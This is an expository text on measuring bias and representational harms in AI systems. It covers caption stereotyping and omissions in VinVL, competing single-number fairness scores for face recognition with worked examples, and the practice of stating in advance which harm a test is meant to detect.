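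The estimates can't be taken at face value. The words flagged in VinVL's captions include "villager", "homeless" and "clown", but "villager" is often neutral, and "clown" is accurate if the photo shows one. The upper bounds are even less informative because they include every innocent use of a word that has one insulting meaning. The COCO result is consistent with a system that never insults anyone or one that does so in about one caption in 18.

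Results also depend on the word list. Zhao and colleagues searched the human captions in COCO's training set for profane words and found them in 0.40% of sentences. At that rate, about 350 of the roughly 86,800 human captions for the photos in the VinVL study would contain profanity, about six times the estimate of 58. Part of the difference may come from the photos, since the two studies used separate parts of COCO.

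### People left out, and women called girls

Captions can also demean people without insulting words, for instance by leaving them out. Wang and colleagues measured how often VinVL's captions failed to mention people in COCO photos where people filled more than 10% of the picture. The rate was 1.13 percentage points higher for darker-skinned people than for lighter-skinned people, with a margin of error of 1.57 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 2.7 points.

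The gap was 0.22 points in VinVL's labels and 0.03 points in the human captions, each with a margin of about 0.7 points. The researchers note that none of the gaps is statistically significant but suggest that the system as a whole may be amplifying the harm. The order of the three figures fits that idea, but the margins overlap. The human captions also had an advantage because the researchers combined five for each photo, and one writer could make up for another's omission. The result is inconclusive, and halving the margin would take about four times as many photos.

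The researchers had no group labels for Conceptual Captions, so they could only check whether VinVL mentioned the people whom the human caption mentioned. VinVL did leave some people out, but the check also produced false alarms. For example, one human caption included the phrase "a pop of color", and the software interpreted "pop" as "father".

Another technique looks for four insults that depend on who is in the picture: calling Black men "boys", calling women "girls", wrongly mentioning a weapon in a photo of a Black person, and calling Black people animals. The researchers found at least one of these in 27 of VinVL's captions for COCO and 45 for Conceptual Captions. Calling women "girls" was the most common. This may be partly because the photos include far fewer Black people than women, so the low counts for the other three insults don't show that VinVL rarely produces them when describing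 Black people.

The last technique counts captions that use "female" as a noun for a woman, which reduces her to one aspect of her identity. The count for VinVL was zero on COCO and two on Conceptual Captions. The true total is probably one, because one of the two system captions that the researchers reproduce contains the phrase "happy female high school student", in which the software misread an adjective as a noun. Apart from such errors, this result can be taken closer to face value than the others, because what the software counts is almost the same as the harm.

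### Why the system looked better than people

VinVL did better than people on several of these counts. In the COCO captions, people used listed words 58 times and "female" as a noun 33 times, while VinVL did neither. People also used at least one of the four context-dependent insults in 178 captions, compared with 27 for VinVL.

Wang and colleagues attribute the results for listed words and "female" to VinVL's less varied captions. The usual training method for captioning systems favours the most likely sentence, so many different photos can get a caption like "A person playing tennis". Rare words, including insults, drop out. Zhao and colleagues found a similar effect in the six earlier systems, whose captions were mostly more emotionally neutral than those people wrote.

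Rarity may not be the whole explanation. "Japanese" appeared 69 times in the training captions and "soaked" 61 times, yet one of those systems never used "Japanese" and used "soaked" six times. Another system used racial or cultural terms for 14 photos, ten of which had no such term in any human caption. A system that rarely uses ethnic words can still apply them wrongly.

The comparison also favours VinVL because COCO has five human captions for each photo, while VinVL wrote one. If each human insult appeared in only one of a photo's five captions, the 178 cases would amount to about 36 per 17,360 captions, which is not clearly different from VinVL's 27. The same adjustment reduces the 58 captions with listed words to about 12, which is still well above zero.

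A word-list test therefore favors vague captions. A system that described every photo as "a person outdoors" would get a perfect score, even though its captions would be useless to a blind reader.

### Fixing one test at a time

The repair to try depends on the stage where the harm first appears. If the human captions contain a harm that the human labels do not, the developer could collect new captions and retrain the system. If the harm appears only in VinVL's captions, the developer could try changing the language model.

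The researchers warn against developing a fix for one measurement technique without checking it with others. Their example is making a system less likely to mention animals in photos that also show people. That would reduce the risk of calling a Black person an animal, but it could also remove the guide dog from a caption about a blind woman. Only a test for missing objects would detect that omission.

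Filtering out listed words has similar problems. Deleting an adjective usually leaves a grammatical sentence, but deleting a noun may not. If a filter removed "clown" from a caption about a portrait of a crazy clown, the caption would no longer mention a person, so the system would do better on the word-list test and worse on the test for people left out. Some words, such as "twink", a slang word for a young gay man, are insulting only in certain contexts or from certain people. A filter that removes them can erase a group, as Tumblr's ban on adult content did.

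The researchers list more varied captions among the remedies for other harms. These captions might mention women's ties more often, but they might also bring back some of the rude words that bland captions avoid.

### What the measurements establish together

The benefit of combining techniques is clearest in the same 17,360 COCO captions, where the word lists flagged none and the search for context-dependent insults flagged 27. "Girl" can demean an adult woman, but it is an ordinary word that would not be on a list of insults. Someone who used only the word lists would have concluded that VinVL's captions contained no demeaning language. With only the context-dependent search, they might have blamed a crude vocabulary, which the word lists make unlikely.

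The two stereotyping techniques also complement each other. The search for unsupported words found captions that mentioned wine that wasn't in the image, and the regression found ties that the captions omitted. Together, these results suggest that a person's apparent gender affects both what VinVL adds and what it leaves out. The evidence for the omissions is firmer because it doesn't rely on selected examples.

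The comparisons with people also suggest that bland captions may explain results that seem to conflict. Bland captions contain fewer insults. They may also mention fewer people and objects, but this is a hypothesis because the gap in mentioning people could be due to chance.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar contrast when they matched photos of darker-skinned people with similar photos of lighter-skinned people. They trained software to guess from a caption which group the photo showed. When the software used a numerical summary of the caption's meaning, it was less accurate with captions from the newer systems than with human ones, but when it used only which common words appeared, it was more accurate with the systems' captions. In one system's captions, "road" was a stronger sign of a darker-skinned person than "street". The VinVL study would treat a mismatch between these two words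 as noise, but here it carried information about race. This difference is harmless, but the same test could also detect harmful differences in wording.

In the terms of Katzman and colleagues, the paper's main results come mostly from incidence and performance tests, with distribution tests in the supplement. None of the techniques the paper describes changes a photo. Editing the face of someone wearing a tie, and leaving everything else alone, would test more directly whether VinVL's mention of the tie depends on gender.

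Wang and colleagues reported no particularly surprising harms, and noted that their photos might not include the situations in which such harms arise. Applying more techniques to the same photos doesn't solve that problem. The collection has so few darker-skinned women that even a serious problem with how VinVL describes them might not have shown up in any of the counts.

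## Reducing face recognition errors to one number

Wang and colleagues could leave their results as a list because nobody had to approve or reject VinVL. Face recognition tests usually inform a decision, since airports, police forces and shops buy the software and regulators want to know whether it discriminates. The tests also produce too many figures to take in at once. NIST's table of false matches covers people from five regions of birth, in five age groups and of two sexes, so each algorithm has 50 false match rates (FMRs) in addition to its false non-match rates (FNMRs). Researchers have therefore proposed formulas that combine these error rates into one score.

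### The case for a single score

A buyer has to decide whether to sign a contract. Howard (2022), who tests face recognition at a laboratory in Maryland, pointed out that regulation also ends in a binary outcome, while testers can work with a continuous scale. To reach a yes-or-no decision, someone has to weigh two kinds of error across many groups and balance the result against accuracy. The social harm from each kind of error differs from one use to another. People will do this weighing with or without a formula, but a formula makes them write down the weights and apply the same ones to every supplier.

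A long list of figures also lets suppliers quote the flattering ones. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which sells face recognition, announced that NIST's one-to-many test had put it in the top tier for fairness in its false positive identification rate. That rate is how often a search for someone who isn't in the database returns a match anyway. The claim may well be accurate, but a buyer would still need to check whether the same software misses people in some groups more often than others.

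Testers can mislead themselves by comparing only false matches. In *Fairness in Biometrics*, de Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2020) show this with a hypothetical system that serves three groups unequally. At a strict threshold, its false match rate (FMR) is zero to three decimal places for every group, which would suggest equal treatment. But at the same threshold, the system rejects 11% of genuine pairs (two photos of one person) in one group and 61% in another. They argued for a score that covers both types of error at one threshold.

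Grother (2026), a NIST scientist, stressed in the presentation *Face Recognition* that the agency's benchmarks are neither certification nor procurement. Anyone who certifies or buys a system has to decide how to get from the benchmark tables to a verdict.

### Why the two gaps differ

Any score that combines FMR and FNMR mixes two problems with different causes. Gaps in FNMR come largely from the photographs. NIST's examples are poor lighting that under-exposes dark-skinned people, strong lighting that over-exposes fair-skinned people, and a camera at a fixed height that photographs very tall or very short people at an angle. An operator can often narrow such a gap with better lights and an adjustable camera, without changing the algorithm.

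Gaps in FMR appear even when every photo is excellent. As with the X-ray models, one group's scores may be higher than another's, so more pairs of strangers from that group cross the shared threshold. NIST suggests that one cause may be too few of that group's faces in the training data.

False match rates can differ greatly between groups. Grother showed one algorithm's results for men aged 20 to 35, using good-quality application photos and a threshold intended to falsely match about 1 in 33,000 pairs of strangers. The rate was about 1 in 24,000 for two men born in Poland, 1 in 1,600 for two born in Vietnam and 1 in 1,550 for two born in Ghana. A better camera wouldn't help the men born in Vietnam or Ghana. The operator could raise the threshold for everybody, which would cause more false non-matches, or buy a different algorithm.

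The division between photo problems and algorithm problems is imperfect. Grother showed that very small images, such as a face 32 pixels by 24, and faces turned far to one side also raise the FMR. If a street camera produces more false matches for one group, the camera's position could be part of the cause.

The consequences of errors also differ, as they do between a locked phone and a police search. A false match in a database search can harm either the person in front of the camera or the person on file. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, Porcha Woodruff was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking after a false match. She was eight months pregnant, but the surveillance footage showed a suspect who was not. By March 2026, at least nine such wrongful arrests had been documented in the United States.

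A false non-match can benefit the person. In one of NIST's examples, someone who was refused a visa applies again under another name, and the search fails to find the earlier application. A higher rate of these errors therefore burdens a group when its members unlock their phones, but may help some of them when they apply for visas. A formula that measures only the size of the gap between groups gives both cases the same score.

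### What NIST publishes

NIST reports one-to-one results for the two errors in separate tables, each with its own threshold and photos. It measures false matches by comparing high-quality portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, at a threshold that gives an overall FMR of 0.00003. It measures false non-matches by comparing medium-quality photos from airport immigration desks with high-quality portraits, at a stricter threshold that gives an overall FMR of 0.00001. No single installation would produce both sets of figures, so adding a gap from one table to a gap from the other doesn't describe any system in use.

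Each table gives several measures of spread, including the worst group's rate divided by the best group's, the worst divided by the average, and the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The false match table also compares particular groups directly, such as women with men, people over 65 with people aged 20 to 35, and people born in East Africa with people born in Eastern Europe. These comparisons are valuable because a measure of spread doesn't show which group is worse off.

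The one-to-many tables have fewer summary columns. NIST reports the Gini coefficient and the worst rate divided by the geometric mean, and notes that ISO/IEC 19795-10, a 2024 international standard, mandates both. The standard therefore does not choose a single measure. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) likewise describes it as requiring results for each group without prescribing a single score.

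When a system searches a database, its false match rate also depends on who is in the database. In one of NIST's examples, a search with a photo of an East Asian woman who was not in the database returned a false match about 200 times as often as a search with a photo of a European woman. But the database held 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 Eastern European women, and more people of similar appearance means more chances for a false match. If false matches rose in proportion to those numbers, the imbalance would explain a factor of about three, leaving a factor of roughly 60 unexplained. NIST warns that these rates don't carry over to databases with a different mix of people, so a summary score built from them doesn't either.

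In September 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* reported that the leaders in NIST's one-to-one test had changed but the differences between demographic groups remained.

### The formulas

Suppose a tester has one error rate for each of n groups, x₁ to xₙ, with mean x̄. Three common measures describe how far the rates spread.

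- Max/min ratio = largest x / smallest x
- Max/mean ratio = largest x / x̄
- Gini coefficient = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) / (2n²x̄)

The Gini coefficient is half the average difference between two groups' rates, divided by the average rate. It is zero when all the groups have the same rate. Some testers use the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n rates, in the max/mean ratio. The geometric mean is less sensitive than the ordinary mean to one very high rate.

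Other formulas combine the spread in FMR with the spread in FNMR, using a weight α between 0 and 1 that reflects how much the tester cares about false matches.

- Fairness Discrepancy Rate = 1 − [α × (largest FMR − smallest FMR) + (1 − α) × (largest FNMR − smallest FNMR)]
- Inequity Rate = (max/min ratio of FMR)^α × (max/min ratio of FNMR)^(1 − α)
- GARBE (Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability) = α × (Gini of FMR) + (1 − α) × (Gini of FNMR)

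De Freitas Pereira and Marcel proposed the Fairness Discrepancy Rate, NIST scientists proposed the Inequity Rate, and Howard and colleagues proposed GARBE. A system with perfect equality scores 1 on the first two and 0 on GARBE. A higher Fairness Discrepancy Rate is better, whereas a higher Inequity Rate or GARBE is worse.

Each formula reflects a judgment about what makes a difference between groups serious. *Beyond base metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) describes combining many group results into one number as an additional and often overlooked modelling step.

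### A worked example

The table gives the FMR of two invented systems for each of four groups, in units of 0.00001. A value of 1 means one false match in 100,000 comparisons between different people.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 2.75 |
| System B | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 5.5 |

Group 1 does equally well under both systems, and the other three groups get more false matches from B. The measures of spread still give conflicting results.

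| Measure | System A | System B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max/min ratio | 8 | 10 | A |
| Max/mean ratio | 2.9 | 1.8 | B |
| Max/geometric mean ratio | 4.8 | 2.4 | B |
| Gini coefficient | 0.48 | 0.34 | B |

In A, three of the six pairs of groups differ by 7 and the other three don't differ. Counting each pair in both directions, the differences add up to 42, so the Gini coefficient is 42 / (2 × 16 × 2.75), or 0.48. In B, the six differences are 3, 6, 9, 3, 6 and 3, which add up to 60 when counted the same way, so the coefficient is 60 / (2 × 16 × 5.5), or 0.34.

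B scores better on these measures because its error rates are high for the middle groups. These errors raise the mean, so Group 4's rate of 10 stands out less. Someone could improve system A's Gini coefficient simply by making the system less accurate for Groups 2 and 3.

A defender of the Gini coefficient could fairly reply that systems should be compared only at the same overall error rate. The operator of B could raise the threshold until B's mean FMR fell to 2.75, the same as A's. If that halved every group's rate, B's figures would be 0.5, 2, 3.5 and 5. The worst-served group would have a rate of 5 under B and 8 under A, so a buyer who cared most about that group could reasonably prefer B, although Groups 2 and 3 would still have lower rates under A. NIST's table of false matches compares algorithms at the same overall FMR.

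The drawback of this reply is that a higher threshold makes B reject more genuine pairs, which will show up only in the FNMRs. The Gini coefficient also stays at 0.34, since halving every rate leaves the proportions unchanged. It is the same for the version of B that is better for nobody and the version that is a reasonable choice. A measure of relative spread therefore needs the actual rates beside it.

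The score also depends on how testers draw the groups. Suppose Group 4 and Group 3 are the same size and the tester of system A merges them. The merged group has a rate of 4.5, and the max/min ratio falls from 8 to 4.5 although the software hasn't changed. Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, give a starker case with three groups that have 5, 5 and 10 errors. Adding the first two together makes the Gini coefficient zero. They recommend that anyone who reports such a score also report the groups and their sizes. NIST's grouping is a compromise, since it combines neighbouring countries to get enough photos but doesn't put East and South Asians into one "Asian" group.

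### Auditing the combined scores

Howard and colleagues checked whether the combined formulas behave sensibly on real error rates. They copied by hand the results for 126 algorithms from an annex to a 2019 NIST report. For each algorithm, the annex gives the FMR and FNMR of eight groups defined by race and sex, all at one threshold. The images were US police mugshots, and officers had recorded each person's race and sex.

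They set three criteria for a usable score:

1. The gaps in FMR and FNMR should contribute to it in an intuitive way at ordinary weights and realistic error rates.
2. It should have recognisable reference points, most simply a fixed minimum and maximum.
3. Testers should be able to calculate it even when a group has no errors.

The Fairness Discrepancy Rate fails the first criterion because operators keep false matches far rarer than false non-matches. For one algorithm in the data, the false non-match rate ranged from 1.29% to 6.54% across the groups, and the false match rate ranged from 0.001% to about 0.05%. The worst-served group's false match rate was 50 times the best-served group's, but the gap was only about 0.05 percentage points, compared with 5.25 points for false non-matches. With equal weights on the two gaps, the algorithm scores about 0.9735. Removing the gap in false matches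 would raise the score only to about 0.9738.

The same thing happened across the data. With equal weights, over 95% of the scores fell between 0.9 and 1. The gap in false matches typically did not account for half of the total until α reached 0.99. A regulator who set α at 0.5 to give the two errors equal importance would in practice have ignored false matches.

The Inequity Rate avoids this problem by using ratios. The algorithm described above has an FMR ratio of 50 and an FNMR ratio of about 5, which gives an Inequity Rate of about 16 with equal weights. But the scale has no upper limit, so it is hard to judge whether 16 is bad. Across the 126 algorithms, the equal-weight scores ranged from 2.4 to about 26. If any group has no errors of one kind, the formula divides by zero and gives no score. This becomes more likely as testers split people into smaller groups.

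GARBE met all three criteria. Its scores ranged from 0.165 to 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its FMR and FNMR parts were similar in size, so changing α had roughly the effect a user would expect. *A comparison of differential performance metrics* (2024) applied the three criteria to systems that recognise people by voice, and again only GARBE met them.

These results are a good reason to prefer GARBE to the other two formulas, but the three criteria concern how easy a score is to interpret, and Howard and colleagues wrote both the criteria and GARBE. None of the criteria requires a system to score worse when it is worse for some groups and better for none, and GARBE doesn't have that property. If systems A and B had the same FNMRs, GARBE would rank B as fairer.

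Howard and colleagues' procedure for choosing a system has the same problem. They plot each algorithm's overall FNMR against its GARBE score and drop any algorithm that another beats on one measure and at least matches on the other, which cut the list from 126 to nine. On the shortlist, the most accurate algorithm had an FNMR of about 0.22% and a GARBE of about 0.54, while another had an FNMR of about 0.38% and a GARBE of about 0.37. They leave that choice to the people designing the system, which is sensible. But system B would match A on FNMR and beat it on GARBE, so A would be dropped before the designers could consider it. This could happen in their data because NIST had set each threshold to give one particular group an FMR of 0.00001, as with Group 1 in the example, so the overall FMR could differ between algorithms.

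### One system at several thresholds

A score also applies to only one threshold. At a fairly loose threshold, the system that de Freitas Pereira and Marcel invented had an FNMR of 0.1% for the best-served group and 7.1% for the worst. At a much stricter one, the figures were 11.4% and 61.4%. The difference grew from 7 percentage points to 50, while the ratio shrank from 71 to about 5. So the Fairness Discrepancy Rate, which uses differences, fell from 0.963 to 0.750, which indicates a less fair system. A measure that used the ratio of FNMRs would have improved greatly.

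Öztürk and colleagues found the opposite pattern for false matches in real models. In a study published in March 2026, they asked nine openly available vision-language models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was that two photos showed the same person. They dropped one model because it gave only two different answers. The table shows the gaps in FMR between four ethnic groups at four thresholds for FaceLLM-8B, the most accurate of the remaining eight. The photos came from IJB-C, a public collection.

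| Overall FMR | Largest difference | Max/min ratio | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.2 points | 1.6 | 0.10 |
| 5.1% | 2.0 points | 1.5 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 1.2 points | 4.9 | 0.31 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 points | Infinite | 0.39 |

As the threshold gets stricter, the difference shrinks almost to zero while the other two measures rise. A supplier could use the first column of results to claim that strict settings make the model fair, while a critic could use the last to claim that they make it unfair.

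The bottom row is weak evidence for either of them. The sample contained only 670 comparisons between African faces, and some were between two photos of the same person. At an FMR of 0.1%, a tester would expect less than one false match among them. A sample this small can easily have no false matches by chance, which makes the ratio infinite.

The same study shows that inaccurate models can earn good fairness scores. On RFW, a second collection with equal numbers of pairs from four ethnic groups, a model called Ovis1.5 had the best Gini coefficient, 0.02. But at the threshold where its two kinds of error were equally common, it was wrong about 49% of the time, roughly as often as random guessing. FaceLLM-8B had a worse Gini coefficient, 0.29, but was wrong only 29% of the time. Guessing scores well because it produces similar error rates for every group. Howard and colleagues make the same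 point with a system that rejects every pair, and so has an FMR of 0% and an FNMR of 100% for every group.

A single score also doesn't show which group is worse off. On IJB-C, white people had the highest error rates under five of the eight models, while on RFW, African people had the highest under all eight.

Scores from different studies, and sometimes from the same one, aren't directly comparable. The version of the Gini coefficient that Öztürk and colleagues used can't exceed 0.75 with four groups or 0.5 with two. Howard and colleagues multiply by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of groups, so the maximum is always 1. Öztürk and colleagues cited Gini coefficients as evidence that gender gaps were smaller than ethnicity gaps, since the largest values at an FMR of 10% were 0.123 for gender and 0.172 for ethnicity. With the multiplier, gender's value becomes 0.246 and ethnicity's 0.229,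 which reverses the order. Their conclusion probably still holds, because the differences and ratios also tended to be smaller for gender, but the Gini comparison adds little support.

Some testers avoid choosing a single threshold by giving each group its own, usually the one at which the system works best for that group. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports such results for comparison with older work, but calls them overly optimistic and strongly discourages their use. In an example from De Freitas Pereira and Marcel, a system with a single threshold rejected two typical genuine pairs of women but accepted two typical genuine pairs of men from the same dataset. A lower threshold for women would have hidden that failure, but most installed systems use one threshold for everyone.

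Testers have so many choices to make that they could defend many different scores for the same software. Fime's *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems* reports that 19 fairness metrics, compared under varied conditions, can lead to different conclusions, and that the right metric depends on the type of bias. Fime did this work with academic partners, and Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, presents it as showing that no single metric is reliable. Fime sells testing services, so it benefits if clients need expert help choosing a metric, but the arithmetic of systems A and B supports the same conclusion without relying on Fime.

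### When a single score is defensible

The worst group's error rate is a better basis for a pass mark than a measure of spread. If a regulator requires that no group's FMR exceed 0.00009, system A passes with a worst rate of 0.00008, and system B fails with 0.0001. A supplier can't pass this test by making the software worse for other groups, because that would reduce the spread but not the worst rate.

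The rule has two weaknesses. Its result depends only on the worst-served group, so system A gets the same result as a system with a rate of 8 for all four groups. A supplier could also meet a limit on false matches by raising the threshold until the software rejects large numbers of genuine pairs. A regulator can fix the second problem by also limiting each group's FNMR, with both rates measured at the threshold and on the kind of photos that the operator will use. The rule then uses two numbers but still gives a yes or a no.

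A measure of spread is more useful for narrowing a long list of systems, as long as they all have the same overall FMR and a reasonable FNMR. It is also easier to defend when one error clearly does more harm than the other. For example, a shop that watches for known shoplifters should worry most about accusing innocent customers, so it can rank suppliers on false matches alone.

When both errors matter, the weight α can change which system scores as fairer. For example, one system might have a Gini coefficient of 0.8 for FMR and 0.2 for FNMR, and another 0.6 and 0.5. With equal weights, the first has the better (lower) GARBE score, 0.50 against 0.55. With α at 0.8, the second has the better score, 0.58 against 0.68. The order changes at an α of 0.6. A buyer who knows which side of 0.6 their priorities fall on should fix the weight before seeing the scores. Otherwise, they should treat the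 two systems as tied on fairness and use the group rates to choose between them.

Whichever score it uses, the report should give each group's FMR and FNMR, with the number of comparisons and errors behind them, because a rate based on one or two false matches could change greatly in the next test. It should also give the threshold, the kind of photos, how the tester assigned people to groups, and the exact formula, including any multiplier or weight. Readers can then recalculate the score with a formula that suits their own use, and see whether a system scored best because it made fewer errors on its worst-off group or because it made more errors on the others.

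## Stating in advance which harm a test should detect

Katzman and colleagues recommend stating explicitly which type of harm a test is meant to detect. A buyer who fixes the weight α before seeing any scores makes a similar commitment, by deciding early which error worries them more. Readers can't infer the harm from a report that gives only a method and a number, because each of the five kinds of test can be used to detect any of the four representational harms.

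Katzman and colleagues found that the reasons behind published tests were often unclear. Researchers treated a property of a system as self-evidently bad and rarely connected it to a concrete harm. Even the word "stereotyping" may be too vague, since *Fairness with Respect to Stereotype Predictors* notes that existing measures of stereotypes cover many concepts and can give conflicting assessments of the harm.

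### When a near-perfect score is bad news

Suppose, with invented figures, that a photo tagger's "woman" and "man" tags match a test's labels for 99% of the people pictured, and for at least 98% of those with each skin tone. A tester worried about erasing would see this as good news, because the software in *Gender Shades* did far worse on darker-skinned women. But the same result is evidence of harm to a tester worried about reifying, as in Katzman and colleagues' grid.

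The two testers would also want different remedies. If the score had been 90%, the first would have asked for more training photos of the groups with the most errors. The second would want the gender tags removed at either score.

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 people in the test are non-binary. A system with only two gender tags must be wrong about all 20, so its true accuracy can't exceed 98%. A score of 99% means that the test mislabelled some of these people or left them out.

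However, a less accurate tagger also assigns gender from appearance, so the harm doesn't begin at 99%. High accuracy mainly makes the mistaken belief that gender is visible more convincing. The most direct evidence of reifying is the existence of gender tags, which a search of the tag list would show. A tester who had named reifying as the concern would probably have run that search and skipped the accuracy test, so naming the harm first can change which test is worth running.

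A tester concerned about erasure also needs to specify whose erasure they mean. The system has no tag for non-binary people, so it erases them even though the 99% figure is reassuring about darker-skinned women.

### Choosing the analysis after seeing the results

Testers who haven't stated in advance which harm they are looking for can run many analyses and report the one they like. Meding and Hagendorff (2023) called this "fairness hacking," after p-hacking, in which scientists try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. In fairness testing, a company may look for an analysis that shows no gap, while a critic may look for one that shows a gap.

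One way to make a fair system look biased is to apply the same measure to many different groups. At the usual 5% significance level, a test on a perfectly fair system gives a false alarm one time in 20. Across 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A critic could report that false alarm and leave out the other 19 results.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 20 tests must then be significant at the 0.25% level, and the chance of any false alarm falls back to about 5%.

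Correcting for multiple tests makes real gaps harder to detect. Meding and Hagendorff trained a model on a US health survey to predict how much medical care people use, then checked it for gaps on 134 yes-or-no attributes, including race. The error rates for the two racial groups differed by 6.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.1. After correction for 134 tests, the interval ran from −0.4 to 13.1. Because it now included zero, the gap no longer counted as significant. A company could hide a race gap this way by testing a hundred irrelevant attributes and applying a correction that looks rigorous. If the tester had chosen race and one measure in advance, no correction would have been needed.

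The other way is to keep the group the same and vary the measure. For race, four of the 12 measures that Meding and Hagendorff calculated pointed to bias against white people and eight to bias against Black people. Correcting for chance can't settle this disagreement, because the measures assess different things. Meding and Hagendorff advise testers to choose a measure in advance and justify the choice.

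Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, showed that fixing the measure is not enough. They trained 61,440 models to predict whether Americans on low incomes had public health insurance. Their measure was the largest gap between racial groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate, so 0 meant equal treatment and 1 was the worst possible score. They then calculated this measure in 28 ways for every model, by varying three choices:

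- whether to compare every racial group separately or the largest group with everyone else
- whether to leave some groups out
- whether to use all the test data or only part of it, such as one county.

For about 95% of the models, the best and worst scores differed by at least 0.9. A model with a typical spread scored 0.638 when Simson and colleagues used all the data and every group, but a perfect 0 under another of the 28 methods.

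Very small groups probably explain some of these extremes. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the training data, and with so few people, one or two wrong predictions can move an error rate from 0 to 1. But leaving out small groups is the kind of choice testers make without mentioning it. Someone testing a photo tagger faces the same three choices and could merge several groups into "darker-skinned", drop people over 80 because there are few of them, or use only studio portraits.

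Simson and colleagues recommend calculating all the plausible scores and examining how much they vary. This protects readers from a hand-picked score, but it doesn't identify which score bears on the harm they care about. A tester can address both problems by naming the main analysis beforehand, then showing how much the result changes under the others.

### Errors that hurt more than others

Many fairness tests give every error the same weight. *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examined how people react to different errors in a series of studies with men and women recruited online in the United States. The studies used gender stereotypes in photo search as their example.

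They began by asking 80 people which everyday objects Americans associate with women or men. About 20 people judged each of the 80 kinds of object labelled in COCO. For 13 objects, more than half of those asked saw a stereotype, such as handbags for women and ties for men. Nobody saw one for 18 others, including keyboards, although earlier researchers had counted wrongly tagging men's photos "keyboard" as stereotyping. A tester who relies on intuition could design a test around an association that few people make.

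Next, 600 people looked at a mock-up of a phone's photo search, which showed five correct results and three wrong ones. Some saw a search for "oven" that wrongly returned photos of women, and others saw one that wrongly returned photos of men. A third group saw the same photos as the first, but the search was for "bowl", which worked because every correct photo contained both objects. Other participants saw a version with hair dryers and toothbrushes.

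The participants then answered questions about who uses such objects, who tends to be the homemaker, and how they felt about women. They also tagged and captioned pictures. The researchers had predicted that errors matching a stereotype would change the answers, but after correcting for the number of comparisons they found no statistically significant effect. They had registered the study publicly beforehand, so readers can see that the prediction failed. The study tested only a brief exposure, and the researchers suspect that long-term studies would better detect changes in beliefs.

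People did report being hurt, though. In another study, 100 people rated how personally harmful they found different errors, from 0 to 9. Women rated errors that matched a stereotype 1.06 points higher than neutral errors. The difference for men was 0.18 points, which chance could explain. In a larger study of 300 people and 60 objects, which asked about feelings such as distress and shame, the differences were 0.67 points for women and 0.33 for men. So if one photo app wrongly tags 30 women "oven" and another wrongly tags 30 women "bowl", they make the same number of errors, but women would probably find the first app's errors worse.

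Errors that go against a stereotype complicate this. In the larger study, women rated errors that matched a stereotype 0.25 points worse than errors that went against one, while men rated the matching errors 0.34 points better, so the difference cancelled out in the average. Men objected most to errors involving things people wear, such as wrongly tagging a man as wearing lipstick. Wang, Bai and colleagues suggest that a sense of threatened masculinity or hostility to transgender people may explain these objections, and argue that, if so, developers should give them less weight.

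A tester who added up reported distress would give those complaints full weight, so a statement of the harm should say who suffers it and why their suffering counts. The ratings are a rough guide because they cover only gender, come from a mostly white American sample, and differ by about a point or less on a ten-point scale.

### What to write down

Recent guidance for testing other kinds of AI system also recommends committing to these choices early. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls for testers to register the harm categories, the rates the test should detect, the sampling plan and the decision criteria before anyone decides whether to release a system. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, includes questions about whether the developers published their plan before building the test and exactly what the test measures.

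A useful statement for a photo tagger would cover seven points. The example below uses invented figures and assumes the tester has 1,000 photos of women doctors and 1,000 of men doctors, in similar clothes and settings.

| Point | Statement |
|---|---|
| Harm | Stereotyping, and in particular the belief that women in medicine are nurses |
| Who suffers it | Women doctors, and women in general, whose standing the belief lowers |
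| Sign of the harm | The tag "nurse" on a photo of a doctor |
| Group labels | The gender each doctor gave when agreeing to the use of the photo |
| Threshold | A score of 0.6 for everyone, the setting that the finished app will use |
| Gap that counts | A rate for women at least three percentage points above the rate for men |
| Meaning of a clean result | At this setting, the gap for doctors like these is below three points. The result says nothing about other jobs or other stereotypes |

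The size of the gap a test should detect determines how many photos the tester needs. If the true rates were 5% for women and 2% for men, a test on 1,000 photos of each would find a statistically significant difference about 95% of the time. With 200 photos of each, it would find one only about a third of the time.

The tester should also decide beforehand how to classify the results. One reasonable rule is to report a problem if the measured gap is at least three points and its 95% confidence interval excludes zero, and to report a clean result only if the whole interval lies below three points. Any other result is inconclusive. If the app tagged 2% of each group "nurse", the interval would run from about −1.2 to 1.2 points, so the result would be clean.

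Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, planned this way for a protocol that tests how language models treat Iraq's regional and religious groups. They have not yet run it on any model. One part checks whether a model answers a request about one group but refuses the same request about another. They calculated that 30 matched pairs of requests would detect only flagrant bias. If the model treated nine pairs differently, about 91% of the refusals in those pairs would have to fall on the same group for the test to detect the bias reliably. They therefore chose 50 pairs, which lowers this share to about 84% if 15 pairs differ. They will also report the smallest detectable effect beside every finding of no difference.

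Their protocol guards against another misleading result. A model that refuses every request treats all groups equally, so they report the share of requests the model answers alongside each comparison. For the photo tagger, the equivalent is the share of doctors who get any job tag. If the developers raised the threshold to 0.95, the app might give almost nobody a job tag, and the gap would disappear.

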